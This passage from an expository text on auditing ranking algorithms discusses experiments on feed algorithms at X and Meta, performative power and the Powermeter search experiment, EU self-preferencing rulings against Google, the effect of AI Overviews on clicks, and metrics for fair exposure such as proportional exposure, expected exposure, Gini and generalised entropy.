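Turning the algorithm on changed all four figures significantly, but turning it off had no significant effect on any of them. Across all the questions on policy and current news, turning it on shifted answers 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The experiment that turned it off had 3,759 participants and the other had 1,206, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of effect. Neither change affected people's party loyalty or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and the other one. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

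Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts were 19.9 percent more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts 3.1 percent more likely. Posts from political activists were 27.4 percent more likely to appear, and those from news organisations 58.1 percent less likely. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. People who switched away from it kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see those accounts' posts.

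This confirms the problem with the follow list. After the experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their *chronological* feeds than people who had never switched. The estimate is rough, because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end and most had not started on the chronological feed. Suppose conservative posts make up 15 percent of a user's chronological feed and 18 percent of the algorithmic one, an amplification of 20 percent. If new follows raise the chronological share to 24 percent and the algorithmic share also reaches 24 percent, measured amplification falls to zero, even though the user now sees more conservative posts because of the algorithm.

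The asymmetry may also have arisen because the two experiments involved different kinds of people. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so those on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were somewhat older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it. The table gives some support to their own explanation, because after seven weeks the people who had switched to the algorithmic feed gave answers close to those of people who had been on it all along.

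The data are from the summer of 2023, about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and X has since changed its ranking code. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can shift opinions within weeks, but it can't show which way X's feed shifts them now.

### Why did Meta's experiments find no political effect?

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran a similar test on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting users from the algorithmic feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes didn't change significantly. Companion experiments that reduced reshared posts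 and content from like-minded sources also left political attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

Gauthier and colleagues interpret this as a result about turning an algorithm off. Meta's participants had already used the ranked feeds, and any lasting influence on their views or on the accounts they followed would have remained during the trial. The X experiment also found no effect from turning the algorithm off, so the two studies agree on that comparison. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, also calls the findings complementary in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026).

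Alternatively, ranking on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 may have had little effect on political attitudes in the first place. The platforms, years and owners differ, so X's algorithm may have had an effect that Meta's lacked. Persistence also can't explain every null result. On X, even turning the algorithm *on* left affective polarization unchanged, so a lasting effect isn't needed to explain Meta's null result on the same measure. The persistence argument is stronger for opinions on policy and current events, which did change on X. Giving a ranked feed to Facebook users who had never had one would test it directly, but such people are probably hard to find.

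Meta's algorithm also changed during the study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Guess and colleagues didn't account for emergency measures that Facebook introduced after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Part of the trial therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Facebook had temporarily adjusted to limit misinformation. This matters most for the finding that the chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content, which may not hold when the comparison is with Facebook's ordinary algorithm.

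Ranking can affect polarization even if comparing it with a chronological feed shows no effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people. After ten days, this had changed how participants felt about the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. Over six months, the alternatives together narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Both effects are small. But the changes in Meta's chronological feed could have offset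 each other, because it removed some uncivil posts while adding political and untrustworthy ones.

### What a trial on users leaves out

All these trials change the feeds of a limited number of people on a platform that otherwise stays the same. Twitter's control users had unranked feeds, but they followed people with ranked feeds and saw what those people retweeted. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the two groups more alike, and that their figures therefore probably understate the effect of ranking. A trial can also have unmeasured effects on people outside it. If a participant sees fewer hostile posts and shares fewer, that person's friends see fewer too, but the trial surveys only the participant. Sharma and colleagues treat a change in other users' behaviour as a separate intervention, which changing one person's feed doesn't test.

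Creators have even less reason to respond to a trial. Suppose a commentator's angry posts reach 100,000 people, 1 percent of whom are in an experiment that halves the reach of such posts. The commentator loses 500 viewers and probably doesn't notice. If the platform applied the same rule to everyone, the commentator would lose 50,000 and might start writing differently. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, the published version of Milli and colleagues' paper, notes that the Meta experiment doesn't capture any effect of ranking on what people post. Posts in the chronological feed came from the same creators, who may already have adapted to the algorithm, and switching a participant to that feed couldn't undo the adaptation.

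Stray and colleagues expect that their alternative rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because journalists and politicians would have a reason to post more constructively. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it. Creators might instead learn which phrases a classifier labels as constructive and add them to posts that are as hostile as before.

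## How much can a search engine steer people by reordering results?

A search engine can change which website a person visits by moving one link, whereas a feed may take weeks to change someone's opinion. A shop that depends on search traffic will want to know how many customers it would lose if it dropped from first place to second. A regulator will want to know, more broadly, how far the search company could redirect people if it chose to.

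*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to measure how much a platform can steer people. A platform's performative power is the average change in participants' behaviour that it can cause through a given set of actions. "Performative" refers to predictions that help make themselves true. For example, if a search engine puts a link first because it predicts that people will click on it, more people will click on it.

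### Measuring power over a population

The definition is

P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

- U is the set of participants, |U| is their number, and u is any one of them, such as a viewer on a video site.
- F is the set of actions open to the platform, and f is one of these, such as a new ranking rule.
- z(u) is what participant u does now, such as how many minutes of news the viewer watches each day.
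- z_f(u) is what u would do if the platform took action f.
- dist is the distance between the two, here the difference in minutes, ignoring whether it is a rise or a fall.
- E averages over the element of chance in people's behaviour, and Σᵤ adds up the results for all participants.

Performative power is then the largest average effect of any available action. Suppose a site has 100 viewers and two possible new rules. The first would lead everyone to watch ten more minutes of news. The second would lead 50 people to watch an hour more and 50 to watch an hour less. The second rule leaves average viewing unchanged, but it changes each person's viewing by 60 minutes, so the site's performative power is 60 minutes.

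The participants in this definition can be the people looking at a page, and an action can rearrange the whole page, so the effect includes any clicks one link takes from another. The auditor can estimate the average effect by showing different rankings to randomly chosen groups of people. They don't have to work out how a single item would have done with its rivals held fixed, the question that had two correct answers in the earlier example of four job candidates.

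Here, Hardt and colleagues assume no interference between people rather than between items, meaning that what the platform shows one viewer doesn't affect what another viewer consumes. That is plausible for search advertisements, but less so for posts that people share with their friends.

The result also depends on which actions F contains. If F includes deleting a website from the results, the search engine can take away all of that site's clicks, which is true but uninformative. It is more useful to know what the company could achieve with changes too small for users to notice.

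Hardt and colleagues designed the measure with competition law in mind. The usual measures of market power rely on prices or market shares, which are hard to apply to a free service whose competitors are unclear. A regulator that overlooks a competitor will miscalculate market shares, but performative power would still reflect that competitor, because people who can easily go elsewhere are harder to steer. In a simplified model, Hardt and colleagues show that a firm's performative power can fall to zero when just two firms offer perfect substitutes.

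### A lower bound from search advertising

To calculate P exactly, an auditor would have to test every action in F. But P is the maximum effect of those actions, so measuring the effect of one action in a good experiment is enough for a lower bound.

Hardt and colleagues obtained such a bound from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. The search engine ordered advertisements by a score, so the study could compare ads that had narrowly won the first slot with ads that had narrowly missed it. Being in slot 1 instead of slot 2 added 0.0048 clicks per impression, where an impression is one display of the ad. The average click rate in slot 2 was 0.02326, so the relative increase was

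0.0048 / 0.02326 ≈ 21%

An ad gets about 23 clicks per 1,000 impressions in the second slot and 28 in the first. If each search counts as a separate participant, the search engine's performative power is at least 0.0048. The true figure is probably higher, because the bound covers only one kind of swap and counts only the clicks on one of the two ads.

### Rearranging results in the browser

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran an experiment on Google and Bing using Powermeter, a Chrome extension they built. When a participant searched, the extension chose an arrangement at random and moved or hid parts of the results page before displaying it. This usually took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for people to notice. A participant who reloaded the page or repeated the search got the same arrangement again. The extension recorded the position and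 type of each item that participants clicked, but not their search terms or the sites they visited.

The researchers needed only the participants' consent to change the rankings, not Google's or Microsoft's, because the extension altered each page on the participant's computer after the search engine had sent it. They distributed the extension through Google's Chrome Web Store, however, so they weren't entirely independent of the company they were auditing. An extension also works only with what the search engine sends, so it can't test a page that Google left out.

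Powermeter used seven arrangements of Google's results page. The first was the normal page. The next three each swapped two of the ordinary results: the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third. The fifth hid the Shopping box, where Google displays products. The sixth hid both that box and the advertisements at the top, and the seventh hid both and swapped the first two results. On Bing, where the researchers expected little data, they tested only the swap of the first two results.

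The changes in the Powermeter study were deliberately small. In the European Commission's investigation of Google's shopping service, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. People who notice worse results may also start to search differently, which would violate the Powermeter analysis's assumption that the arrangement of results in one search doesn't affect behaviour in the next. Feedback from a test round gave no sign that users noticed the study's changes.

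Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers excluded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might still have been conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages where the extension couldn't reliably identify the results, which left 45,625. Google accounted for 98.9 percent of the clicks and Bing for the rest.

Moving Google's first result down one place cut its click rate from 43 to 24 percent, a relative loss of 44 percent. The table gives the other losses relative to the original click rate. The last four rows cover only searches for which Google normally displays a Shopping box.

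| Change to the page | Result affected | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Google: first and second swapped | First | 44% |
| Google: first and third swapped | First | 63% |
| Google: second and third swapped | Second | 39% |
| Bing: first and second swapped | First | 53% |
| Google: Shopping box added | First | 23% |
| Google: box and ads added | First | 44% |
| Google: box added, first and second swapped | First | 53% |
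| Google: box and ads added, first and second swapped | First | 66% |

The researchers measured the effect of adding a box by comparing pages where the Powermeter extension had hidden the box with pages where it had left the box in place. The extension never added anything to a page.

Position strongly affects which results people click, but the results themselves also matter. Whichever result was first got the most clicks on average, though Google's original top result got more clicks there than the results that replaced it. When moved to second place, it still had a click rate of 24 percent, compared with about 15 percent for the usual second result. Part of that difference may be because the result above it was now a weaker competitor.

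Swapping the first two results had a larger effect for searches with more candidate results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the top results of such searches are closer in quality, so people's choices depend more on position. They note that this comparison isn't causal, because they didn't randomise the number of candidates.

Some rows of the table are much less certain than others. The Bing figure comes from about 600 searches. The Shopping box was present for only 3.2 percent of clicks, so the last four rows are based on fewer than 2,000 clicks, divided among the arrangements.

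### The Google Shopping case

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its results, often by several places, while displaying its own in a prominent box. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. The combined changes in Powermeter are a mild version of this conduct, so the researchers treat their effect as a plausible lower bound on that of Google's conduct.

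Losing clicks on Google matters more to a company that depends on Google for most of its visitors. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore multiply the loss by the share of traffic that it affects. In their thought experiment, a comparison site gets 80 percent of its referrals from Google and is among the top two results for 70 percent of those. They take the 66 percent loss measured for the first result, and reduce it by a fifth because the loss for a second result may be smaller:

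0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 30%

Google could then redirect about 30 percent of the site's traffic. The 80 percent is realistic, since the Commission's decision reported that Google supplied up to 82 percent of comparison sites' traffic in Europe, but the 70 percent is an assumption. The 66 percent includes the effect of ordinary advertisements, although the case was about Google's treatment of its own service. Using the 53 percent measured for the box and the swap alone lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, which is still a serious loss for most businesses.

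### Power, harm and adaptation

A large effect doesn't show that anyone was harmed, because moving a fraudulent shop from first place to second may redirect as many people as moving an honest one. Hardt and colleagues see high performative power as a reason to investigate further, and say that a finding of harm needs additional arguments. An auditor can't establish harm just by comparing the ranking with an unordered list, since selecting and ordering the options is part of the service a platform provides (Franck and Peitz, 2026, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*).

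The Powermeter experiment also leaves out how businesses respond. Franck and Peitz distinguish comparisons that hold prices and sellers fixed from comparisons that let them adjust to the new ranking, and warn that the two can give opposite answers about whether a ranking rule is good for people. They describe a simple rule,

score = value − α × price

in which a higher α gives more weight to low prices. Suppose hotel A is worth €100 to a guest and costs €70, while hotel B is worth €80 and costs €55. With α = 1, A ranks first, and a guest who books it gains €30. If the site raises α to 2, B ranks first, and a guest who books B gains only €25. An experiment lasting a few days would therefore find that the change costs guests €5 each. But if hotel A then cuts its price to €64 to get first place back, its guests gain €36. The change has become an improvement.

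Searchers can adapt too. If a search engine put worse results first for months, people might learn to read further down the page or switch to another search engine. Powermeter was designed to avoid this response, so its figures apply to people who still trust the order they see.

Finally, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues studied what they call a convenience sample. They recruited people they trusted, personally or by email, and all the participants had agreed to install the extension. Reweighting the data by age or background could correct for known differences from the wider public, but not for unknown ones. The Commission's 2017 decision reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom when a result moved down two places. This gives some support to the average figure, but little information about groups who may rely on the top result more than others do.

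### The ban on self-preferencing

The EU's Digital Markets Act now bans "gatekeepers" from favouring their own services in rankings, and the Commission doesn't have to show how many people the favouritism steered. Gatekeepers are large companies whose services the Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and users. They must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to their rankings.

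On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million under this rule (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The €890 million total includes a separate fine concerning Google's app store. According to the decision, *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026), Google favoured its own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games over similar services from other companies.

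According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, the Commission first asks whether Google offers a service distinct from its search engine within or alongside the results, then whether other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and then whether Google treats its own more favourably. "Ranking" covers every form of relative prominence, including how often a service appears, how much information it displays, and whether it has pictures or interactive features. Google objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm, and the Commission replied that it had no duty to investigate effects.

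The effect that a browser experiment measures therefore doesn't determine whether a ranking is legal. A box can break the rule even if nobody clicks on it, and a lawful change in ranking can redirect millions of people. An experiment is more useful for checking a remedy. Google may either give rivals the same prominence as its own services or remove the prominence of its own, and it has to demonstrate that its measures work. An auditor could randomly show volunteers the old or new design and measure whether the new one leads more of them to rival services. If it doesn't, the new design may still give Google an advantage, or people may simply prefer Google's service. The auditor could distinguish between these explanations by swapping the positions of Google's service and a rival's.

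The self-preferencing ban also covers only some of the reasons a platform might have for steering people. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, define recommendation power as a combination of information power, which is control over which options people notice and compare, and intermediation power, which comes from businesses' dependence on the platform to reach customers. In the Shopping calculation, the loss of clicks corresponds roughly to information power and the 80 percent share of referrals to intermediation power.

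Franck and Peitz compare platforms with an independent adviser and list fifteen objectives that might lead a platform to recommend something different. These include promoting its own offers, selling prominence and keeping users engaged. Franck and Peitz conclude that the Digital Markets Act limits some uses of recommendation power but doesn't regulate that power as such. Suppose a search engine demotes a shop to make room for an unrelated company that pays a higher commission. The shop loses as many visitors as it would if the search engine had promoted one of its own services instead, but the search engine hasn't favoured itself. The Act's requirement of fair ranking conditions might still apply. Click data can show how many visitors the shop lost in both cases, but not why the search engine demoted it.

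### When an AI-written answer comes first

Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the links for some searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses browsing data in which about 18 percent of Google searches produced one. On pages with an overview, people clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits and on a source cited in the overview in 1 percent. On pages without one, they clicked on a search result in 15 percent of visits.

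These figures can't show how much of the difference the overviews caused, because Google may display overviews for questions that people would have settled quickly anyway. A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen provides better evidence. They followed 1,000 users for two weeks and found that overviews substantially reduced clicks on ordinary results, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026). *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) puts the reduction at 38 percent and reports a 33 percent rise in searches that ended without a click. Users did not report being more satisfied.

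A measure based on shares of clicks would miss much of this. Powermeter sends a record only when a participant clicks, so it doesn't record searches without a click. Suppose 1,000 searches lead to 150 clicks on results, and the first result gets 43 percent of them, or about 65. With an overview on the page, the same searches lead to only 80 clicks. If the first result still gets 43 percent, it receives about 34 clicks and has lost nearly half of its visitors. An auditor therefore has to count all searches, including those that end on the results page.

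The auditor also has to record which sources the overview cites, because citations can matter separately from the ranking of links. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* notes that Reddit is one of the sources that overviews cite most, though it often isn't among the top results. Other research found that overviews increased engagement on Reddit, in contrast to the paper's own findings for Wikipedia.

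A summary can steer people even if they visit no website. Someone who asks for a good plumber may read one name in the summary and phone that company. The definition of performative power covers this case if z(u) is the plumber the person hires, but the auditor would have to ask participants what they did after the search.

The European Commission's July decision does not cover AI Overviews. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to them and to AI Mode, another AI search feature, and the Commission said talks would continue. The ban on self-preferencing depends on whether an AI summary is a separate Google service or just another form of search result, which is hard to decide.

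A browser extension could measure the effect of showing a summary by hiding it at random, as Powermeter did with the Shopping box. The extension couldn't show how the summary would have differed if Google had drawn on other sources, because only Google can generate that version. An auditor could insert a substitute into the page, but participants would then read the auditor's advice instead of Google's, and some might act on it.

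## How is exposure measured, and what counts as a fair share?

An auditor who suspects that a recruitment site disadvantages women needs to know how much of recruiters' attention women get across all the lists they appear in, and how much they ought to get. Swapping two search results is too narrow a test for this, because it shows only how many clicks one link loses. Once the auditor has decided how people read a list, measuring attention is mostly arithmetic. Deciding what share is fair is a moral choice, and two reasonable choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same system.

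### From positions to exposure

Researchers usually give each position a weight that stands for the attention it attracts. A common formula is

weight = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

An item's exposure is the sum of its weights over many lists. The figures below are averages per list, and a group's exposure is the average exposure of its members.

Suppose a site ranks four candidates by relevance, which here means the share of employers who would find the candidate suitable.

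| Rank | Candidate | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (man) | 0.82 | 1.000 |
| 2 | B (man) | 0.81 | 0.631 |
| 3 | C (woman) | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 4 | D (woman) | 0.79 | 0.431 |

The women's mean relevance is 0.795, about 2.5 percent lower than the men's 0.815. But the women's mean exposure is 0.465, which is 43 percent lower than the men's 0.815. (The men's two figures match by coincidence.) The site may have judged everyone correctly and ignored gender. The gap arises because the weights fall much faster than the relevance scores.

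Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use a similar example with three men and three women, where the two groups' average relevance differs by 0.03. They say that the women get 30 percent less exposure, but the paper's weights give an average exposure of 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, which is 45 percent less.

### The weights depend on the screen

The logarithmic weights come from a standard score for search quality, not from a study of how recruiters read. In the Powermeter experiment, Google's top result kept 56 percent of its clicks when it moved to second place and 37 percent when it moved to third. The formula predicts 63 and 50 percent, so it gives the lower places on Google too much weight.

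Other assumptions about reading change the result for the same four candidates dramatically.

| How employers read the list | Weights | Women's exposure compared with men's |
|---|---|---|
| They read all four profiles | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Equal |
| After each profile, 90% go on to the next | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 | 19% lower |
| Logarithmic weights | 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 | 43% lower |
| After each profile, half go on to the next | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 75% lower |
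| They stop at the first suitable candidate | 1, 0.18, 0.03, 0.01 | 97% lower |
| They see only the top match | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 100% lower |

*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) tested a model like the one in the last row because services such as Uber present only the top match by default. At the other extreme, a software agent that shops for a customer might read every item.

When readers stop at the first suitable item, an item's exposure depends on its rank and on how suitable the items above it are. Candidate C ranks third, behind two people who would each satisfy about four in five employers, so only 3 percent of employers get as far as C. If those two people would each satisfy only one in five employers, 64 percent would get that far. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) reports that the organisers of a public competition in fair ranking used a model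 of this type.

An auditor can estimate the weights by randomly swapping results, as Powermeter did. Otherwise, they should calculate the gap under several plausible sets of weights and report the range. If women get less exposure under every set, the auditor can be confident of the gap's direction but not its size.

### Equal exposure

The simplest standard requires the groups to have the same average exposure. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of the field, expresses the violation as a difference:

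gap = |mean exposure of men − mean exposure of women|

In the example this is 0.815 − 0.465 = 0.350. Applied to individuals, the same standard requires every item to have equal exposure.

Equal exposure is based on the moral view that everyone on the list has the same claim to be seen, however the system rates them. Biega and colleagues suggest two situations where this is appropriate. One is a list that doesn't answer a query, such as the candidates on an election website, who have to appear in some order. The other is a ranking that the auditor suspects is biased but can't confidently correct.

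For most searches, the standard is too strict. Someone with a burst pipe doesn't want piano teachers to get the same exposure as plumbers. A site could satisfy the standard by shuffling its whole catalogue for every search, but it would then be useless to customers and therefore to providers.

### Exposure in proportion to relevance

A more demanding calculation takes the quality of the match into account. For any two items or groups i and j, it requires

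exposure(i) / relevance(i) = exposure(j) / relevance(j)

Singh and Joachims apply this to groups, while Biega and colleagues apply it to individuals and call it equity of attention. They take the idea from theories of distributive justice in which people's rewards should be proportional to what they contribute. In the example, the ratio is 1.00 for the men and 0.59 for the women. If the same total exposure were divided proportionally, the men would get 0.648 and the women 0.632.

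The usual practice of sorting by relevance also has a moral defence. Ekstrand and colleagues describe a principle of "fitness", under which goods should go where they produce the most benefit. On this view, the best candidate should always come first, because attention is most useful to employers when it goes to the candidates they are most likely to want. This conflicts with the proportional standard, under which a candidate who is 1 percent better doesn't deserve 58 percent more attention.

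Saito and Joachims (2022) argue in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* that nobody has given a principled justification for any particular rule relating exposure to relevance. If exposure were proportional to the square of relevance, the women's fair exposure would be 4.8 percent below the men's instead of 2.5 percent. The choice of zero point for the relevance scores matters even more. If the site subtracted 0.75 from every score, the order of the candidates and the differences between their scores would stay the same, but the women's mean relevance would be 31 percent below the men's. This is a particular problem for customer ratings, because three stars out of five may in practice mean that something is bad.

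The standard can also be impossible to meet. Suppose one candidate has a relevance of 1 and three others have 0.01 each. The strong candidate's proportional share of the total exposure would be about 2.49, but no candidate can get more than 1 per list. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) therefore relaxes the rule. A more relevant candidate must not get more exposure per unit of relevance than a less relevant one, but the less relevant candidate may get more than the more relevant one by this measure.

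### When relevance scores carry bias

The proportional standard takes the relevance scores as given. Biega and colleagues assume that the system's scores are proportional to true relevance, and *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) defines a group's relevance as the average relevance the system infers for its members. If those scores are biased, the fair share an auditor calculates from them will be biased too.

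Suppose a flaw in the system halves both women's scores, to 0.40 and 0.395. The order of the list doesn't change, and the women still get 43 percent less exposure than the men. But their mean relevance now appears to be 51 percent lower, so by this calculation they get more than their fair share, even though the system is biased against them.

Accurate scores can raise the same problem. Singh and Joachims point out that the men in their example might have a small advantage because 3 percent of employers are biased against women. The relevance scores would then correctly predict what employers want, and exposure in proportion to those scores would give women less exposure because of that bias. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish between data that misrepresent the world and data that accurately represent an unjust one. Better measurement can fix only the first kind. For the second, the auditor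 has to decide which differences between candidates should count as merit, which according to *Fairness in Ranking* depends on one's view of equal opportunity.

Reporting both standards is sensible when the auditor doubts the scores. Equal exposure shows the whole gap, and proportional exposure shows how much of it the system's own scores would justify. In the example, the two standards give nearly the same result because the scores justify a gap of only 2.5 percent.

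### Sharing first place over many lists

No order of the four candidates satisfies either standard in a single list, because somebody has to come first. Over many lists, however, the site can vary the order. It might put the men first in half the lists and the women first in the other half (A, B, C, D and C, D, A, B). Or it might rotate all four candidates so that each holds every place equally often.

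Biega and colleagues measure the remaining unfairness to individuals as

unfairness = Σᵢ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|

where Aᵢ is candidate i's share of all the attention and Rᵢ is the candidate's share of all the relevance. (They let both quantities accumulate from list to list. The table gives the average per list.)

| | Fixed order | Alternating groups | Rotating all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of A, B, C, D | 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 | 0.75, 0.53, 0.75, 0.53 | 0.64 each |
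| Women's exposure compared with men's | 43% lower | Equal | Equal |
| Unfairness to individuals | 0.271 | 0.165 | 0.012 |
| Relevance lost by employers | None | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The last row compares the sum of relevance times exposure with its value under the fixed order. Employers lose almost nothing, because the candidates are almost equally good. To make the groups' exposure exactly proportional to their relevance, the site would put the men first in about 523 of every 1,000 lists.

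Sharing exposure lowers ranking quality more when the items differ more in relevance. In one of Biega and colleagues' simulations, relevance fell exponentially down the list and only first place received attention. No reordering was possible if each list had to keep even half of its original quality. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* provides some evidence from real users. At a computer science conference in 2020, half of the attendees who used a paper recommendation system got rankings adjusted to be fairer to the papers. The researchers conclude that high levels of fairness were possible with a small loss in usefulness. That is encouraging, but a slightly worse suggestion matters less to someone choosing which talk to attend than to an employer or a patient.

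Taking turns also requires enough lists. Biega and colleagues simulated it with real Airbnb listings, using guests' ratings to measure relevance. When only the first place received attention, the unfairness among Geneva's 1,728 listings returned to nearly zero only about once every 1,728 lists, after a full round of turns. An auditor who looked at 100 lists would find that most hosts had received no attention, even if the system was treating them fairly. But a host with rent to pay might reasonably object to waiting that long, so the auditor has to choose and justify a period over which unfairness should even out.

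### Expected exposure in a randomised ranking

A site doesn't have to keep track of whose turn it is. It can draw the order at random for each search, using probabilities that it has chosen in advance. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, define an item's expected exposure as its average over all possible orders:

expected exposure(d) = Σ P(order) × weight(d's place in that order)

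Their standard is that, for a given search, items of the same relevance should have the same expected exposure. They calculate the target by imagining a system that always puts more relevant items above less relevant ones and shuffles items of equal relevance. The error is then

error = Σ (expected exposure − target)²

The moral view is that like cases deserve like treatment. It includes no rule for how much more attention a better item deserves, so an item in a higher grade can take the top place every time.

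The result therefore depends on how finely the auditor grades relevance. If all four candidates count as "suitable", the target exposure for each is 0.640. The fixed order has an error of 0.193, alternating the groups reduces it to 0.048, and a full shuffle reduces it to zero. But if the auditor treats 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 as four different grades, the fixed order becomes the target, and the women's 43 percent disadvantage counts as fair. Coarse grades are easier to defend, since few relevance scores are accurate to the second decimal place. Diaz and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may need a different target when lower grades go mainly to one group.

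They expand the error into parts that are worth reporting separately:

error = Σ (expected exposure)² − 2 × Σ (expected exposure × target) + a constant

The first sum measures how unequal the exposure is, and the second measures how much of it goes to relevant items. Shuffling the entire catalogue minimizes inequality but wastes attention on irrelevant items. A fixed list of the best items directs attention to relevant items but distributes it unequally. A regulator can't tell from a single error score which of these problems a system has.

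Diaz and colleagues also insist on measuring exposure separately for each kind of search. If exposure only has to even out over all searches, a site could make up for a plumber's poor placement by recommending the plumber to someone looking for a piano teacher. This would raise the plumber's total exposure without bringing in any work. The organisers of the 2020 competition took a similar approach. They measured authors' expected exposure by asking participants to submit several rankings for each query.

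### How concentrated is the exposure?

Other measures ignore relevance and groups, and describe how unequally exposure is spread across all providers. Concentrated exposure is a moral concern even if nobody has discriminated. If a few record labels hold nearly all the listeners, independent musicians have little chance to grow and listeners hear less variety.

The best known of these measures is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income:

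Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2n² × ē)

Here eᵢ is provider i's exposure, ē is the average exposure and n is the number of providers. The coefficient is 0 when all providers have the same exposure and approaches 1 when one provider out of many has all the exposure. For the four candidates in fixed order, it is 0.179.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, use a family of measures called the generalised entropy index:

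GEI(α) = Σᵢ [(eᵢ/ē)^α − 1] / (n × α × (α − 1))

with separate formulas for α = 0 and α = 1. The auditor chooses α. A low value gives more weight to providers with very little exposure, and a high value gives more weight to those with a great deal. The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. For the four candidates, GEI(1) is 0.055, and 68 percent of that lies between the men and the women. Alternating the groups lowers it to 0.015, all of it within the groups, because A still gets more exposure than B, and C more than D.

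Choosing a different α can change which system looks fairest. Li, Feng and colleagues compared eight methods for making recommendations fairer, using data on video games, beer and Amazon products. They tuned each method to keep about 90 percent of the original recommender's accuracy. On the beer data, with one of the two underlying recommenders, FairRec had the lowest inequality among breweries for α = 0 (0.89, compared with 1.22 for ElasticRank). For α = 2, ElasticRank did better than FairRec, with 1.56 against 1.95. FairRec also had the best Gini coefficient, while ElasticRank had the best Shannon entropy, another common measure. A company could therefore choose its measure after seeing the results and truthfully report that the method it preferred was the fairest by that measure.

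The choice of target can also change which system ranks as fairer. Suppose one publisher offers 80 games and another offers 20. System X divides exposure equally between the publishers, and system Y divides it 80 to 20. X is perfectly fair if each publisher deserves the same total exposure, and Y is perfectly fair if each game deserves the same exposure. Li, Feng and colleagues use the average exposure of a provider's items, so they would prefer Y. Biega and colleagues' method can add up the scores of a company's items, which gives bigger organisations more exposure. They call the fairness of this a policy issue. An auditor should choose both the target and α before looking at the results.

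Providers with no exposure also complicate GEI(0), which requires dividing by each provider's exposure. In the data on games from the Steam platform, the original recommender gave no exposure to 23 of the 42 providers. Li, Feng and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant to every provider's exposure. With the smallest constant they tried, the methods FOCF and PMMF scored 1.77 and 1.96, so FOCF looked fairer. With a larger but still tiny constant, PMMF's score fell to 1.30 and the order reversed. The number of providers with zero exposure is more informative, because the constant has no meaning outside the calculation. FOCF left no providers without exposure, and PMMF left two.

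Even that count can hide small providers, because the researchers merged all those with fewer than ten items into a single provider before the analysis, including 614 in the beer data. They warn that this may conceal disparities among small providers, who are often the ones auditors worry about most.

### Scores with misleading scales

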